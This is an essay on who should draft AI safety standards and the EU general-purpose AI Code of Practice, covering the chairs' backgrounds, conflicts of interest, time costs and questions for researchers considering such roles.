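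Government institutes employ people who run tests, but can spare few of them. Torchio and Goodger put the British institute's staff at 250. The AI Office had about 140 in April 2025, and Eunews (2025) notes that this included administrative assistants. The AI Office also has to supervise the whole Act, so it could hardly have assigned nine technical experts to draft for ten months. It benefited instead from the British government's training, because Zacherl, Rajkumar and Anderljung had all worked for that government before becoming vice-chairs.

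Employees of AI companies know best what a test costs and how a release decision is made, but they would be writing rules for their employers. They also know their own company's methods best, so an engineer who has used only one testing tool might unintentionally write its features into a clause. Lawyers who advised the Code's drafters to build on providers' experience also warned that the text "should not endorse or refer to specific commercial solutions", according to IAPP's *Report offers drafting recommendations for EU's general-purpose AI code of practice*. Company researchers are probably most useful for giving evidence and reviewing drafts. Work on standards can also take time away from research on their company's unreleased models, to which nobody outside has the same access.

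### Were the Code's chairs the right people?

Padova and Thess, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, a firm that advises technology companies, called the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI "academically skewed" in an article for IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. They feared that the Code would neglect practical experience and complained that providers of general-purpose models made up only about 4% of the participants.

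The description of the chairs is fair. Nine of the 13 worked or studied at universities, and only Zacherl's biography names a large AI developer. He had worked at DeepMind on simulated environments for training groups of AI agents. Rajkumar had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco, and Anderljung a consultant at EY Sweden. None of the biographies mentions a job that involved deciding whether a general-purpose model was safe to release. (The lobbying paper *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* is less accurate in describing the working groups as led by "members of civil society".)

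The consequences seem smaller than Padova and Thess feared. Four per cent of 1,000 participants is about 40 providers, and the drafters expected the safety rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time, so most of those companies could probably have taken part. The companies also had their own workshops with the chairs, and the European Commission had listed a fourth set for late March 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting.

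The chairs made at least one mistake that someone from a developer might have avoided. Their first draft required model reports to match internal documents, a rule they dropped in the next draft after respondents objected. Correcting mistakes caused by inexperience takes time, but consultation can do it fairly easily. A conflict of interest would be harder to correct, because outsiders might not know that it had shaped a clause.

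The second criticism was that most of the chairs worked outside the EU. Digital Watch reported that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the chairs' "international expertise". But Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, dates their question to the week before the appointments, so they can't have been objecting to the people chosen. They asked how the Commission was selecting chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate text so quickly. One of the three was Voss, whose head of office had just argued for appointing a significant number of experts of international standing, so they were probably worried about too little international expertise rather than too much.

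Zenner and Kutterer argued for looking abroad because many leading AI safety experts work outside the EU, the Act requires codes to take international approaches into account, and foreign companies would more readily accept a text written partly by people they knew. They also wanted strong European representation. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* adds that the AI Office first leaned towards drafting behind closed doors and opened the process after public and political pressure. On that account, the chairs from American, British and Canadian institutions were part of a concession to critics.

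MediaLaws' worry about foreign influence still matters, but an expert's workplace is a poor guide to who influences them. A Dutch former parliamentarian at Stanford is hardly an agent of American policy, while a researcher in Paris could depend on grants from American companies. Rules about funding would address the worry more directly than rules about location.

### Specialists for an afternoon

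Cihon, who in 2019 had urged researchers to join standards committees, later suggested a way to spare them most of the work. Large companies employ staff to follow standards bodies and bring in colleagues when a question needs them, and he thought AI laboratories should do the same. These staff could take a researcher to a single meeting or ask the safety team to comment on a draft submission. He added that individuals could play this role for the whole field, and gave Barrett's work with NIST as an example.

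Sending one full-time standards expert to a committee in place of several specialists could save a lot of research time. Suppose a standard covers five topics, each with its own specialist. If all five joined the committee for a day a week, together they would spend about 1,800 hours a year on it. If the standards expert attended instead and asked each specialist for 15 hours, the specialists would spend 75 hours, or about 4% as much.

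Having a standards expert consult specialists works best when a question has an answer that someone can write down. Suppose a draft says that a provider "shall test the model with adversarial prompts". The standards expert sends the clause to an evaluator, who replies that a model that resists ten attempts may fail at the thousandth. The evaluator proposes that the provider record how many attempts the testers made and which tools they had. The standards expert turns this into a comment and defends it at the meeting. Definitions and thresholds also suit this method. A specialist can quickly list the systems a definition wrongly includes or leaves out, and can say whether any existing test could detect that a model had crossed a threshold.

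Much of a chair's job could also go to someone else. The AI Office said that chairs would mainly combine other people's submissions, moderate discussions and keep the drafting moving, and might also set agendas, schedule meetings and report on progress. Few of these tasks need someone who can design an evaluation. Padova and Thess accepted that consultants might do the administration, but objected to letting them screen submissions and draw conclusions. They had a point, because whoever summarises 354 submissions in ten pages decides which arguments the chairs will see. That person should therefore know the subject fairly well, but need not be a specialist.

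The method fails when the text changes during a negotiation. If a company offers to accept outside testing provided that the word "independent" is removed, somebody has to decide within minutes whether to agree, and the evaluator who explained the clause three weeks earlier is no longer there. She can say in advance which wording she prefers, which she would accept and which would make the clause useless, but she can't foresee every offer.

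It also fails for votes, because a country's position on a standard comes from its mirror committee, where a visitor has little standing. ECOS describes a similar problem when ISO or IEC leads the work on a standard that Europe will adopt. European consumer, environmental and trade union groups can comment during the public enquiry, but they cannot attend the international meetings where the comments are resolved.

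JTC 21's drafts are confidential, so a standards expert can't email one to a specialist at a university. The specialist would probably have to join the national committee, or answer general questions without seeing the text. The Code's chairs had the same problem in the last three months, when no current draft was public.

### Widening the pool

The AI Office asked its chairs to work about 15 hours a week for most of a year without pay. This ruled out people who needed to be paid for that time and favoured those with secure salaries, tolerant employers or grants. Paying all 13 chairs for 600 hours each, at the rate of a researcher who costs $200,000 a year, would have cost about $870,000. A fee could make chairs look dependent on the Commission, but a flat payment to their employers to replace their teaching would reduce that risk.

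Credit from employers costs less, but there is little evidence that drafters get it. The University of Pisa's computer science department publicised its professor's part in the second code, on labelling AI-generated content, in *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. Zacherl includes his past role as a vice-chair among his credentials in *Individual Signatories*, a list of people who signed a call for AI red lines. So drafters and their employers think the role is worth mentioning, but neither example shows that it helped anyone get a job or a promotion, which would matter much more to a doctoral student than an announcement on a website.

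Conflict-of-interest rules also decide who can serve. The AI Office required candidates for chair to declare their interests but said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed. If the Office committed to publishing them, it could accept people with minor past links to companies, because critics could judge those links for themselves. A waiting period before chairs could join a company covered by the Code would deal with conflicts of interest from later employment. It should be short, perhaps a year, since a long one would deter the junior researchers who most need work.

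Training could bring in people who know the technology but have never run a committee. Zenner and Kutterer wanted chairs with both kinds of experience, and the AI Office asked candidates to show that they could moderate large discussions and synthesise comments. Few evaluators have done either. Some training exists for civil society groups, and ECOS recommends that the Commission consider paying for more, but its proposals are mainly about including under-represented groups. A researcher who joins JTC 21 needs narrower training in how to turn "test the model thoroughly" into a requirement that an auditor can check.

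Nationality is an obstacle mainly on the European committees. Researchers in countries without a CEN or CENELEC member can work through ISO and IEC instead, which is often a good route into European standards. According to ECOS, 34.4% of CEN's standards had originated at ISO and 74.4% of CENELEC's at IEC as of June 2023. AI has been an exception so far, since the Commission refused to accept the main international standard on managing AI for the Act's purposes. An American who wants to influence European AI rules would probably do better to send test results to a European colleague who has a committee seat, or to volunteer for the next review of the Code.

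### Tests before accepting a role

A researcher who has an invitation in hand can ask herself these questions.

1. Would someone nearly as good take the seat? For a chair's role the answer is probably yes, since Zenner and Kutterer reported that numerous respected international experts had expressed interest before the AI Office chose anyone. For a small country's mirror committee it may well be no, and the national standards body can say who else covers the subject.

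2. Is the subject ready for a rule? Krier, commenting on the forum post by O'Keefe and colleagues, pointed out that good standards first need a lot of work on measurement. Cihon suggested a regular survey of experts on which practices are mature enough to standardise. The nearest existing thing is the survey of 76 experts by Uuk and colleagues, who mostly favoured procedures such as audits and incident reporting. For a technical method, a cruder check is whether two unconnected teams have got the same result with it. If they haven't, running the second test is likely to be a better use of her time than drafting.

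3. Would 15 hours be enough? If the organisers want help with one definition or threshold, she can offer a written review and keep her research going.

4. Could she carry on if the work took a third longer than promised? The AI Office asked the Code's chairs for about seven months and needed more than nine. Delay isn't inevitable, though. The labelling code began in November 2025 with a seven-month timetable and came out in June 2026.

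5. Does her experience fit the text? For the labelling code, the AI Office put people with technical backgrounds in charge of the group on labelling methods, and specialists in media and law in charge of the one on deepfakes, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice*. An evaluator who would spend most of her time on copyright or company governance has little reason to accept.

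6. What will she be able to show for it? She should ask which material she may publish before signing a confidentiality declaration like the one that binds the Code's chairs until 2030, and ask her employer for time off teaching in writing.

7. What would make her leave? Reporters Without Borders left the Code's drafting in April 2025, complaining of a lack of guarantees on the right to information and of "the exorbitant weight of industry in the process". The process went on without it, so a participant shouldn't expect a departure to stop a text. But the organisation could publicly say why it was going, whereas a chair bound by confidentiality could announce that she had resigned without being free to describe the clause that made her do it.
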